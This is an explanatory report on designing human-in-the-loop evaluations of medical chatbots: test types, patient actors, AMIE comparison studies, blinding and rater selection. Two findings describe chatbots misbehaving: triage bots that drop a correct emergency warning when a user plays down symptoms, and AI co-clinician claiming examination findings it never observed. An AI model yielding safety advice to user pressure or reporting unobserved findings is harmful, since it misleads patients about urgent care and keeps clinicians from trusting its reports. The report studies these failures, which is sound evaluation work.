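# Evaluating medical chatbots in multi-turn consultations with patients: designs with human participants and raters, and their limits

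## What a consultation evaluation is and who takes part in it

A medical chatbot is a program that talks with people about their health in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Some only answer questions. Others hold consultations, in which a patient describes a health problem and the chatbot asks about it, explains and advises over several turns. A consultation evaluation measures how well a chatbot does this. One party is a patient or plays one, the chatbot takes the doctor's role, and another party scores the conversation. The evaluation is called human-in-the-loop if people take the patient's role, score the conversation, or do both.

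Most medical benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare models) do not test consultations with patients. *InclusionMed*, a survey and ranking from November 2026, screened 388 candidate benchmarks, kept four and added one of its own. All five mainly concern the work of health professionals or administrators rather than the needs of patients and the public. The survey included only benchmarks that its team could rerun and on which models' scores differed. Patient-facing tests exist, but few would meet these requirements.

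### Three kinds of test

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and has had a headache for two weeks that painkillers barely help. Her jaw also aches when she chews, but she blames a bad tooth and does not think to mention it. A new headache at her age and pain on chewing suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden and permanent blindness. Doctors treat it urgently with steroids.

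In a **single question and answer** test, the question contains all the information the chatbot is given. For example, the chatbot might be told that a 71-year-old woman has a new headache and jaw pain when chewing, and be asked for the likely diagnosis. It only has to know the disease. MedQA, a widely used collection of medical licensing questions, works this way. Such tests still measure medical knowledge, as *VeriSim* (2026) points out, but not the ability to interact with a patient. They are also becoming less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* dropped three knowledge benchmarks because current models scored too close to the maximum.

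In a **fixed transcript**, the chatbot reads a conversation that has already taken place and writes only the next reply. Ruth's transcript might include a doctor asking whether eating hurts and Ruth saying that it does. The chatbot must notice her answer, recognise the urgency and explain it to a worried woman, but it doesn't have to think of the question. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria by 262 physicians (count from *ClinConsensus*, 2026), is a test of this kind.

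A fixed transcript can be a long, real conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi, 2026) collected 2,437 threads from an online forum where patients asked physicians follow-up questions. The strongest of five models, GPT-5, gave fully correct answers only 41.2% of the time, and the models' rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn. The questions show how real patients follow up, but they were written in reply to a physician, so they don't depend on what the chatbot writes.

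Some tests resemble a clinical examination but use a fixed transcript at the decisive step. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses cases from the clinical skills part of the US licensing examination. When the chatbot has to choose which physical examinations to carry out, it receives a "ground truth chat history", a reference answer to the previous step, so even a chatbot that would have questioned the patient badly works from a good history.

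In a **live consultation**, the chatbot starts with little more than Ruth's opening statement that she has had a headache for two weeks and wants to know which painkiller to take. Whoever plays Ruth works from a case, a written description of one patient that gives the history, symptoms and usually the correct diagnosis. Ruth's case includes an instruction to mention her jaw pain only if asked. If the chatbot asks whether anything else hurts, it will learn about the jaw pain and can send her to a doctor the same day. Otherwise, it may give accurate advice about painkillers but miss the disease.

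*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) measured how much diagnostic accuracy drops when a model has to gather the information itself. Fifteen models diagnosed the same 1,387 cases twice, once from the complete record and once after up to 20 turns of questioning an AI patient, a language model instructed to play a patient from a written case. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in conversation; GPT-4o's fell from 67% to 32%. The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they brought out only 10 to 37% of the items in the record. Accuracy did not depend only on how much a model uncovered, since Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate in conversation, uncovered just 14%. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but the models' age is less likely to explain why all fifteen did worse.

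A chatbot can also withdraw a correct answer as the conversation continues. *SIM-UT* (2026) had simulated users message three triage chatbots over WhatsApp. These chatbots advise people how urgently they need care. In one typical exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency help, but withdrew the warning after the user played down the symptom without adding new medical facts. A test that ended with the first reply would have counted the chatbot's advice as correct.

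A test that lets the chatbot ask questions may still not measure how well it asks them. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on MediQ, an earlier interactive benchmark, a mid-sized model got roughly 60 to 70% of the cases right from the incomplete opening alone, so it could often guess the answer without asking anything. Their own tasks come in groups that share an opening but have different hidden answers, so the likeliest guess cannot be right every time. For example, the case set could include a second woman of Ruth's age with the same first message. She has no jaw pain, but she fell three weeks ago and takes a daily blood thinner, which together suggest slow bleeding inside the skull. A chatbot that gave both women the same answer would be wrong about at least one of them.

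### Where the live form comes from

Medical schools faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. In 1963 the neurologist Howard Barrows, at the University of Southern California, coached a woman named Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a patient with multiple sclerosis and paralyzed legs, for third-year students. He based the part on a real patient, including her anxiety. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, he also wrote a checklist on which the actor recorded what each student did. The method drew complaints from deans at other schools, and one comment was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School". Barrows and his colleague Stephen Abrahamson published the method in 1964 under the name "the programmed patient".

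This report uses "patient actors" for people trained to play a patient from a written case. Medical schools mostly call them "standardized patients", to stress that the actor plays the part the same way each time. ASPE, the association of educators who work with such actors, attributes to Barrows a definition under which a skilled clinician should be unable to detect the simulation.

A consultation with one actor shows how a student handles only one patient. In the traditional clinical examination, two examiners watched a student with a few real patients, and much depended on which patients the student was given. In 1975 Harden and colleagues in Dundee described an alternative, now known as the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). In 85 minutes, students moved through 16 five-minute stations, each with a set task such as taking a history from a breathless patient. At some stations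 an examiner filled in a checklist that a panel had agreed in advance. In the modern version, trainees see a series of patient actors, and examiners score each trainee on a set form.

An OSCE is useful for comparing chatbots because every candidate meets the same patients and is scored on the same checklist. It also tests a different level of skill from written questions. The 2026 version of *MedQA-CS* by Yao, Zhang and colleagues explains this difference with Miller's pyramid, a ranking of clinical competence from medical education. Written questions test whether a student "knows" and "knows how", while an OSCE tests whether the student "shows how". An examination with actors cannot test the top level, which is what a doctor does in daily practice.

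The OSCE provides a format for observing a consultation but doesn't specify which abilities to assess. To choose these, evaluators of chatbots draw on the competency frameworks for residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training. The ACGME, which accredits residency training in the United States, endorsed six core competencies in 1999. Its *Milestones Guidebook* (2017) lists them as medical knowledge, patient care (including procedures), communication and interpersonal skills, professionalism, learning from one's own practice, and working within the wider health system.

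Headings as broad as these proved hard to use. Edgar, McLean and colleagues (2020) report in *The Milestones Guidebook* that teachers struggled for years to say what the competencies should look like in practice. The ACGME responded with the Milestones, which describe observable behavior at successive levels of skill. The first specialties began to report them in 2013. Anyone who wants to score a chatbot on "communication" has the same difficulty saying what it should look like in practice.

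### Patient, doctor and rater

Every consultation evaluation has three roles to fill, and the choice for each limits what the researchers can conclude.

The person playing the patient need not be a professional actor. *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* lists volunteers from outside the acting profession and coached former patients among those who have done it. Members of the public can play a case without training, and real patients can consult about their own illness. AI patients cost far less than any of these and do not get tired. CRAFT-MD, a testing framework that Johri and colleagues published in 2025, is an early example of their use. However, according to *VeriSim*, many AI patients give an accurate, coherent and complete history as soon as the doctor asks, which people often do not.

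The chatbot under test plays the doctor, but many studies also have human doctors see the same cases. This is how Google's research chatbot for consultations, AMIE, has been studied. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the latest of the AMIE studies, compared it with primary care doctors. Without that comparison, a score of 70% is hard to interpret, because the chatbot may be poor or good doctors may also score 70% on the same cases.

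A rater is a person who scores the conversation using a rubric, which is a set of questions or criteria. Specialists, residents, patients and laypeople can all be raters, and so can the patient actor, as Barrows's checklist showed. But they can't all judge the same things. An actor knows whether the chatbot's explanation made sense to her but will seldom know whether the dose was right. A language model that scores conversations against a rubric is called an AI judge.

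| Role | Who fills it | What researchers can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient actor | How chatbots and doctors handle the same case with a person | Whether ill people would behave like the actor |
| Patient | Member of the public playing a case | Whether untrained users get the right help | How they would act if the illness were their own |
| Patient | Real patient | How the chatbot performs with real illness and real worry | How another chatbot would have done with the same patient at the same moment |
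| Patient | AI patient | How many models compare over many repeatable conversations | Whether the result holds with people |
| Doctor | Chatbot only | How well it meets the rubric | Whether a doctor would do better |
| Doctor | Chatbot and clinicians, same cases | Which did better on these cases | Whether the clinicians work as well in an unfamiliar format |
| Rater | Clinician | Whether the questions and advice were medically sound | How the patient experienced them |
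| Rater | Patient, actor or layperson | Whether the conversation was clear and considerate | Whether the advice was correct |
| Rater | AI judge | How every conversation scores on many criteria | Whether clinicians would give the same scores |

Mixed designs are common. Mohamed and colleagues used an AI patient and an AI judge, but had three residents label 300 of the conversations to check the judge. In *MedPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) used only language models for all three roles, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how closely their AI judges agree with medical experts. A study of this kind can find a weakness worth following up, but it cannot show by itself that patients would be safe.

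### Scale and granularity

Scale is the number of cases, models, and repeat tests of each model on each case. Repeats matter because a language model can respond differently each time it is tested on the same case. Granularity is how finely an evaluation separates abilities and kinds of case. A dimension is an ability that the rubric scores separately, such as history-taking or medication safety. With enough scale and granularity, researchers can draw up a capability profile, which reports a chatbot's separate scores on many dimensions and kinds of case instead of one average.

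An average score can hide large differences between a model's abilities. Of the 22 models in *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth on reasoning tasks and twentieth on tasks that require carrying out actions. In MedPI, the OpenAI models led on most groups of abilities but scored 20% or less on managing their questions and pacing their turns. A hospital that wants a chatbot to take histories would need to know about such weaknesses, which an overall ranking would not show.

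People have to be paid for their time, so a team with a fixed budget must choose between testing more cases and scoring each conversation in more detail. The number of judgments in a study is the product of cases, models, repeats, raters and dimensions. If a team can afford 12,000 judgments, and three doctors score each conversation on ten dimensions, it can test four chatbots twice each on 50 cases. With 100 dimensions, the same 12,000 judgments cover only five cases. The real tradeoff is somewhat less severe, because a doctor who has read a conversation once can answer several questions about it. But this calculation leaves out the actors, who must be present for all 400 conversations in the first plan and must come back when a new version of the chatbot appears. Fajardo and colleagues conclude that studies with actors serve as "occasional audits" and not as a tool for continuous development.

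Their own study did not have to pay a person for each judgment, so it could cover 7,097 conversations with nine models and use a rubric of 105 dimensions. But its 366 synthetic patients are divided among 34 combinations of complaint and purpose, such as asthma with a request for medication advice, which leaves at most twelve patients in each.

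## Running the study with patient actors and comparison doctors

Google's later studies have followed the pattern set by Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a study of AMIE published in *Nature* in April 2025. AMIE and 20 primary care doctors consulted by text chat with 20 patient actors, who played 159 cases between them. The actors answered 26 questions about each consultation, and specialists from a pool of 33 answered another 32. Some accounts give the number of cases as 149 because they rely on the preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024). The journal version added ten cases of patients with no new disease.

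### Writing the cases

An actor needs more information than an exam question provides, because the doctor or chatbot may ask about anything. Medical schools therefore write a case up as a scenario pack, with instructions for the actor and an answer key for the raters. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* includes a complete example. Its patient is Maria Lopez, 38, who has had a dull ache in her upper abdomen for a week. The pack gives her opening words and the facts she should reveal only if asked, such as the ibuprofen she has taken almost daily for two weeks because of a sore knee. It also lists her fear of cancer, three questions she wants answered and symptoms she does not have. The actor should sound slightly tired and hold her stomach now and then. The answer key names gastritis as the probable diagnosis, with two plausible alternatives, and sets out suitable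 tests and treatment.

Two laboratories that prepare OSCEs, one in Canada and one in India, supplied 145 of the 159 packs for the 2025 study. The other 14 were sample packs from the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, so Google did not write the exam for its own chatbot. The cases range from heart and lung disease to neurology and urology. Ruth's case would have fitted, since two of the Canadian patients have giant cell arteritis. The team left out children, psychiatric patients, intensive care and the management of hospital inpatients.

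Scoring requires an answer key, and this affects which patients the study includes. Only 13 of the 159 have no new disease, although most diagnostic work in primary care is ruling disease out, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot that suspects disease too readily would lose few points on this set but would alarm many people in a real clinic. The mix of diseases is also unusual. Four of the 15 Canadian lung cases are tuberculosis, which is rare in Canada. With these differences, a clinic can't expect the same accuracy with its own patients.

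### Actors and comparison doctors

The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with OSCE experience, ten in each country. People with this background know how to follow a scenario pack, but the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* warns that the actors may have described their symptoms in a more orderly and clinical way than ordinary patients would.

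The team also published both consultations for one case there. The patient, Patricia Wilson, 45, had chest pain two hours earlier, probably from angina or a heart attack. The transcripts show that even a practiced actor's answers vary. When the doctor asked what medical conditions she had, the actor gave only her age and what she was taking. When AMIE asked about her medical history, including past surgeries, she mentioned gallstones, which can cause similar pain. AMIE's question was a little more specific, but the doctor had asked for the same information.

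The main result is the difference between the chatbot and the doctors, so the choice of doctors matters as much as the choice of chatbot. All 20 doctors were board-certified in primary care and had finished residency 3 to 25 years earlier (median 7). Each handled about eight cases on average, while AMIE handled all 159, so the study can compare AMIE with the doctors as a group but not with the best or worst of them.

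The doctors' preparation was also very different from AMIE's. They had two practice sessions with the chat program, while Google had trained AMIE for this task on 11,686 simulated text consultations in each round of training. In these simulations, a second copy of AMIE critiqued qualities such as empathy and professionalism, which the actors and specialists would later score. Tu and colleagues accept that the doctors might have done better after a training program of their own.

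### Two consultations for every case

Each actor played each case twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor from the same country, in random order. This crossover design means that the chatbot and the doctors face the same cases. Suppose doctors score 4 on an easy case and 2 on a hard one, while a chatbot scores 5 and 3. If the chatbot saw only the hard case and the doctors only the easy one, the chatbot would score 3 and the doctors 4, even though the chatbot is better on both cases. Comparing scores within each case avoids this error, so a study can reach a clear answer with fewer cases.

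The actor knows the case better the second time and may give fuller answers. Random order prevents this from favoring either side on average, but it does not remove the effect of contrast, which may exaggerate the difference between AMIE and the doctor in both orders. A doctor's brief reply may seem curt to an actor who has just read AMIE's long explanations, and AMIE's replies may seem especially generous to an actor who has just finished with the doctor.

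A doctor who sees the same case twice can also use what they learned the first time. In a pilot for the video study, actors played each case six times, three of them with doctors. To prevent this problem, the team assigned a different doctor to each of those three sessions.

### Text chat and the forms that follow

The actor exchanged live text messages with the doctor or chatbot for up to 20 minutes. Most people use language models through text chat, and it puts the doctors and the chatbot under the same restriction. But doctors rarely take a history by text. They are more used to telephone or video consultations and mostly use text for small matters such as repeat prescriptions.

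The pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* gives some idea of how much the medium matters. AMIE and doctors consulted on the same 20 cases by text, voice and video, and an AI judge scored them. The doctors earned 55.6% of the points by text, 66.7% by voice and 68.9% by video. AMIE earned 72.4%, 73.7% and 79.7%, so its lead shrank from about 17 points by text to 11 by video.

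Some of the doctors' gain came from points for observing the patient, which are hard to earn by text. But their score also rose on history-taking, which does not require a camera, from 57.5% by text to 77.5% by voice, while AMIE scored 78.3% both times. The doctors' lower history-taking score by text may therefore have been largely due to having to type. These estimates are rough because they rest on twenty cases and an AI judge.

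After the chat, AMIE and the doctor each completed a form with three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and recommendations for tests, treatment and follow-up. The form also asked whether the patient needed to be seen in person or by video. Raters can use the form to score conclusions that did not come up in the conversation, but this also rewards filling it in thoroughly. AMIE always listed ten diagnoses, while the doctors listed 5.36 on average. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, so the fairest comparison is whether the first diagnosis is correct.

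### Scoring by three specialists

Three specialists from the relevant specialty and region scored each case. For example, Canadian lung specialists scored the Canadian lung cases. The same three read both consultations in random order, with the answer key beside them. For questions on a scale, the team used the median, or middle score. Scores of 2, 4 and 5 give a result of 4, as do scores of 1, 4 and 5. For yes-or-no questions, the team used the majority answer.

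Most of the questions came from existing forms for assessing doctors. Three specialists rated each of the 318 consultations on 32 questions, which required 30,528 judgments. Right after each chat, the actors answered a separate set of 26 questions, mostly about courtesy, clarity and trust.

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of their 32 questions. The two exceptions were whether it correctly judged the need for an in-person or video visit and whether it avoided making things up. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of their 26 questions. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to only 46 cases. With 58 questions and the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance if there were no real differences, so the team corrected for the number of tests.

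AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, including when only the first one on the list counted. The evidence within individual specialties is weaker, because none had more than 33 cases and AMIE's lead was significant at every list length only in lung disease and internal medicine.

Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. These were about as accurate as the diagnoses from AMIE's own consultations, according to a language model that checked them against the answer key. The doctors had evidently obtained the information AMIE needed, but AMIE was better at interpreting it, a skill that a written test can also measure. This helps explain AMIE's lead in diagnosis. A chatbot can therefore diagnose more accurately than doctors in a live consultation study without being better at asking questions.

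### How style defeats blinding

In a blinded study, raters do not know whose work they are scoring. Nobody told the actors whether they were chatting with AMIE or a doctor, and both AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to reveal it. The specialists read the consultations without being told which were AMIE's. But the team concedes in the supplement that AMIE's style was notably different, which limited how well the blinding could work.

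An actor who played Patricia Wilson in both consultations could probably guess which was with the doctor and which was with AMIE. The doctor types quickly, asks about "hyigh blood pressure" and ends with two sentences telling her to go to the emergency room if the pain comes back. AMIE writes long, orderly paragraphs that explain angina and heartburn, urge her to be seen immediately and describe the tests she can expect. AMIE's advice was also safer here, so its higher scores may not have come from style alone.

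Longer replies can raise scores even if nobody guesses who wrote them. Tu and colleagues suggest that a long, structured reply may look as if more time went into it, and patients tend to be more satisfied when a doctor spends more time with them. Researchers can ask actors and raters to guess who wrote each text and check whether the guesses predict the scores. They can also limit the length of messages on both sides, which makes the comparison fairer but means the study no longer tests the chatbot as people would use it.

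Speech makes blinding even harder. AMIE has no face in the video study, so the doctors had to switch their cameras off and could not build trust through eye contact or facial expression. AMIE was still recognizable by its synthetic voice. The team cites research by Reis and colleagues (2026) in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot. If actors react similarly, failed blinding affects the medical history they give as well as the scores.

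### Images, oversight, repeat visits and video

A healthy actor cannot produce a rash or an abnormal heart tracing, so Saab, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, gave the actors material to send during the chat. The skin photographs and heart tracings came from public datasets, and clinical partners wrote fictional medical documents. Across 105 cases, specialists rated AMIE higher than primary care doctors on 29 of 32 general questions and on 7 of 9 questions about the use of this material. Public images are convenient, but they may already be in a model's training data.

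Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, let AMIE take the patient's history but not give individual medical advice. AMIE then sent a summary, diagnoses and a proposed plan to a primary care doctor, who made the decision. This is closer to how a cautious clinic might use a chatbot, but a fair comparison is harder to find because clinicians do not normally work under such a rule. The team imposed the same restriction on a group of primary care doctors and on a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE did better than both groups across 60 cases. The team acknowledged that the results probably understated what the clinicians could do, because the arrangement was unfamiliar to them.

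Treatment often takes several visits, and a single consultation cannot test whether a chatbot changes its plan when a drug fails. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 cases with three visits each. New symptoms, test results and responses to treatment arrived between visits, and both AMIE and the 21 doctors could consult a library of clinical guidelines. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, against 72% for the doctors. At the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%.

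The gap was widest on whether the recommended treatment was precise enough. AMIE scored about 95% at every visit, and the doctors scored between 62% and 67%. A precise plan names the drug, the dose and how long to take it. Doctors usually enter these details when they write a prescription, so they may have seen less need to type them into a study form. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how they filled in the form rather than what they would have prescribed.

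The referees had doubts about the comparison with doctors. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a physician who had read some of the consultations called one doctor's behavior "highly questionable", writing that the doctor had jumped to a conclusion in a case of rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions. To the same referee, a doctor in another case seemed much more typical. A few transcripts cannot show that the whole group was weak, but the chatbot's lead over them means little if the doctors were not working as they normally do. Another referee pointed out that the guidelines were British while the doctors worked in India and Canada. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* now describes the doctors' and raters' backgrounds, which helps readers judge the comparison.

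In the video study of August 2026, 15 professional actors played each of 100 cases once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text, and once with one of ten US doctors by video. Primary care doctors scored the consultations this time because the team considered them more suitable peers than specialists. Each case had its own 20-point rubric. AMIE earned 83% of the points by video and 75% by text, and the doctors earned 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of the video cases, compared with 77% for the doctors.

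The actors were much less impressed with AMIE than in 2025. They again answered 26 questions from the same questionnaires, but rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on only two, about how well it assessed and explained their condition. The doctors had higher averages for building a partnership and for taking an interest in the patient as a person, but these differences were not significant. The actors, the doctors and AMIE had all changed since 2025, and there were fewer cases, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of video. But one would expect this result if text chat had held the doctors back and long messages had helped AMIE.

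Part of AMIE's lead on the rubric came from points for observing and examining the patient. AMIE earned 74% of these points and the doctors earned 47%. If these items are worth 4 of the 20 points in every case, as they are in Maria Lopez's, they explain roughly a third of the 15-percentage-point gap. The doctors tended to ask questions instead of guiding patients through physical tests on camera. It is unclear whether they should have done more of these tests. The team calls for research on whether such tests are worth the patient's time and effort, and AMIE's first diagnosis was correct almost as often by text (90%) as by video.

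| Study | Form of consultation | Cases | Comparison clinicians | Raters other than the actors | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 2025 | Text chat | 159 | 20 primary care doctors | 33 specialists, three per case | AMIE better on 30 of 32 specialist questions |
| Saab and colleagues, 2025 | Text chat with images and documents | 105 | Primary care doctors | Specialists | AMIE better on 29 of 32 general questions and 7 of 9 about images and documents |
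| Vedadi and colleagues, 2025 | Text chat without individual advice | 60 | Primary care doctors; nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors | AMIE better than both groups |
| Liévin and colleagues, 2026 | Text chat over three visits | 100 | 21 primary care doctors | Specialists, three per case | Plan appropriate at first visit: AMIE 95%, doctors 72% |
| *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, 2026 | Live video | 100 | 10 primary care doctors | 20 primary care doctors | Rubric points: AMIE 83%, doctors 68% |

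The later studies all had fewer cases than the first but did more with each one. The disease management study needed 600 consultations, nearly twice as many as the 318 in the 2025 study, but covered only 100 patients. Three visits by one patient show more about that patient's care than one visit would, but they don't show how the chatbot handles other patients.

The cases may also be getting too easy. The video team suggests that AMIE is approaching the maximum on clinical reasoning in this kind of simulated case. By video, AMIE included the correct diagnosis among its first three in 98% of cases. A better chatbot could raise that figure by at most two percentage points, and adding cases of the same difficulty would not make the difference much easier to detect.

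### A developer testing its own system

Google ran all of these studies on its own chatbot. Its parent company, Alphabet, funded the 2025 study, and all the authors were employees who may own Alphabet shares. Using outside laboratories, unlabeled transcripts and established questionnaires limits how much this conflict of interest could influence the scores. These safeguards do not cover decisions made before scoring, such as the use of text chat, the time limit, the kinds of patients and how much practice the doctors got. Several of these choices could favor the developer's product even if the developer intended no bias.

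Google's disease management study compared AMIE only with doctors, so it cannot show that AMIE is better than other chatbots. Yet Schaekermann (2026) describes AMIE as "best-in-class" in Google's announcement of the study, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*.

Outsiders have few ways to check the results. Google has not released AMIE's code or weights, citing the danger of unmonitored medical use. For the 2025 study, the British sample packs are public and the others are available on request. According to the *Peer Review File*, the physician referee who criticized the comparison doctors had first complained that nobody outside could validate the claims, and later received access to the model. The referee found it slow and thought its many questions were more like a medical student's than a physician's. This is one person's impression, but it differs sharply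 from the scores, and other researchers would need the same access to find out why.

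## Choosing raters: specialists, residents and patients

Doctors can form very different opinions of the same chatbot, as AMIE's specialist raters and its physician referee did. Raters differ in what they notice and how strictly they score. Researchers can reduce disagreement by matching raters to the questions and training them together, but some always remains, so they also have to measure it.

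### What each group can judge

A specialist knows which questions a disease calls for. A rheumatologist reading Ruth's consultation would look for the question about chewing and check that the chatbot sent her for urgent treatment. Specialists are less dependable outside their own field. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three board-certified physicians compared replies from two AI patients in 41 conversations and chose the more realistic one. Their agreement was only 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.48 when the analysis kept only firm choices in areas where the physicians felt confident. Dropping the undecided answers probably explains part of that rise, but the result still supports giving lung cases to lung specialists, as the 2025 AMIE study did.

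Primary care doctors have a better sense than specialists of what a first consultation can reasonably cover, but they may overlook a mistake in specialist treatment. Specialists may mark a chatbot down for omitting something that few primary care doctors would do at a first visit. Seniority may matter too. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, the raters had finished residency about 15 years earlier on average, compared with 4.5 years for the doctors they scored.

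Patient actors can judge how the doctor or chatbot treated them. Tu and colleagues took some of their questions from a guideline that divides a medical interview into six functions, and decided that only one, building a relationship, suited the patient's point of view. They also expect actors to stand in for patients better on some questions than on others. An actor can tell whether a doctor was polite, but because she isn't ill, she has less basis for judging whether the doctor put her at ease.

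Real patients, unlike actors, have the illness, and they may be harder to please. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical trial of AMIE in which patients rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had. But a patient who has just been falsely reassured may still be very satisfied.

### When doctors and patients rate the same conversation

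Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine*, had 12 volunteers play patients in four emergency cases. Each volunteer consulted ChatGPT once and a doctor once. A moderator relayed the messages as text, corrected the doctors' typing and slowed ChatGPT's replies to a doctor's pace. When the volunteers guessed whether they had consulted ChatGPT or a doctor, their guesses were no different for the two, so the blinding seems to have worked.

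An emergency medicine professor read the transcripts and gave ChatGPT 4.50 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 1.75 for the doctors. The volunteers' scores were much closer, at 4.33 for ChatGPT and 3.58 for the doctors on relieving their worries, and 4.67 and 4.50 on being easy to understand. Only the difference on worries was significant. The volunteers did not rate empathy itself, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Still, doctors with so little empathy probably would not relieve their patients' worries this well. The professor may have been looking for expressions of sympathy, which matter less to someone who mainly wants to know what is wrong.

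Raters and actors also disagreed in the AMIE video study. The primary care doctors who scored the recordings gave AMIE 82% for empathy and the comparison doctors 71%, and rated AMIE higher for building a relationship. The ratings from the actors in those consultations did not differ significantly on either measure. In interviews, actors praised AMIE for never rushing them but preferred the comparison doctors' natural rhythm of conversation. An awkward silence may bother the person waiting for an answer more than someone watching the recording later.

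Patients can also rate more generously than specialists. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations* (Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 played both doctor and patient in four pediatric OSCE cases. Three pediatric consultants and three patient volunteers who help run the OSCE rated the conversations. The volunteers tended to give the AI doctor the top mark for organization, while the consultants were split almost evenly between "average" and "good". But the volunteers also noticed that the AI doctor sometimes worked through its questions like a checklist when it should have let the parent or child explain.

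When both groups answer a question, such as one about empathy, researchers should report each group's scores separately, because an average would hide a real difference of opinion.

### Residents as patients, comparison doctors and raters

Residents can do all three jobs in an evaluation. Shah and colleagues had ten internal medicine residents from two US academic hospitals do two of them, playing the patients and scoring the consultations. The study mainly tested AI co-clinician, a Google chatbot that consults by video. Each of the 20 cases had four consultations in random order: one with AI co-clinician, one with a simpler version of it, one with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and one with one of three doctors. A second resident repeated ten of the cases, bringing the total to 120 consultations.

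The team chose residents because many cases involved physical signs, some of which the patient should show only if the doctor asks for the right movement. Someone with medical training knows how an injured shoulder responds when a doctor tests it. After each consultation, the resident filled in a rubric written for that case and a general rubric.

The doctors scored higher than AI co-clinician on physical examination (73% of the points versus 51%) and on detecting warning signs of serious disease (87% versus 67%). Both scored 92% on triage.

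The residents knew when they were talking to a doctor, but not which AI system was which. The doctors were senior physicians at the same two hospitals, so some residents may have been scoring people they worked with. A resident who has used the rubric also knows which question should come next and may unintentionally hint at it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that residents follow examination instructions very precisely and probably use clinical vocabulary, which makes them easier patients than most.

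For future studies, the team recommends professional actors and several reviewers for each consultation. The AMIE video study used professional actors and a separate group of raters, and in that study the chatbot beat the doctors. The two studies also differed in their chatbots, cases and doctors, so this result does not show that the residents were biased.

Park and colleagues compared ChatGPT with four third-year emergency medicine residents, four fourth-year emergency medicine residents and four general practitioners, all from a Korean hospital. In the consultations, the professor gave both ChatGPT and the third-year residents 3.75 out of 5 for clinical accuracy. The fourth-year residents scored 3.50 and the general practitioners 2.75. With only four consultations per group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

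The same doctors also answered 28 written cases, which give a firmer comparison. On a six-point scale for the accuracy of the diagnosis, ChatGPT averaged 5.46, fourth-year residents 4.54, third-year residents 4.21 and general practitioners 3.14. The residents did better than the general practitioners, despite still being in training, because they were working in their own field. A study should report such groups separately, because a combined average depends on how many of each it recruited. These tests took place in autumn 2023, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then.

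Residents can also score transcripts, as three did to check the AI judge in the study by Mohamed and colleagues. They are well placed to check whether a chatbot asked about blood thinners or gave a safe dose. Judging whether a plan suits a particular patient is harder and takes experience that residents are still gaining. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Park and colleagues had residents and specialists score the same consultations, so their results don't show how much this experience affects the scores.

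Medical schools also use residents and senior students as OSCE examiners, and with training they usually give checklist scores close to those of faculty. But a chatbot can fail differently from the students these examiners score. Shah and colleagues found that doctors' fluency varied with their confidence about the condition, while AI co-clinician stayed articulate even when it left out important questions. A rater who has learned to treat hesitation as a sign of weak knowledge would miss the omissions.

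### Training raters and settling disagreements

Training begins with written instructions. Tu and colleagues showed raters a sample conversation with examples of how to score it, and revised the instructions until clinicians in the US, India and the UK rated similarly. Shah and colleagues wrote a scoring manual, had the raters score the same consultations and discussed the differences with them. They finalized the rubric and manual before the study began. Changing a rubric after seeing the results would make it easy to favor one side.

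Practice cases for raters should include mistakes that human doctors rarely make. For example, AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings it had not observed, such as what a stethoscope would have revealed. Raters need to practice checking such claims against the recording.

People who helped write the cases should not rate every aspect of the conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated conversations between chatbots and AI patients with different levels of suicide risk. One had helped write the patient profiles and knew the intended risk levels, so the team excluded that clinician's answers about the patients' risk, openness and realism.

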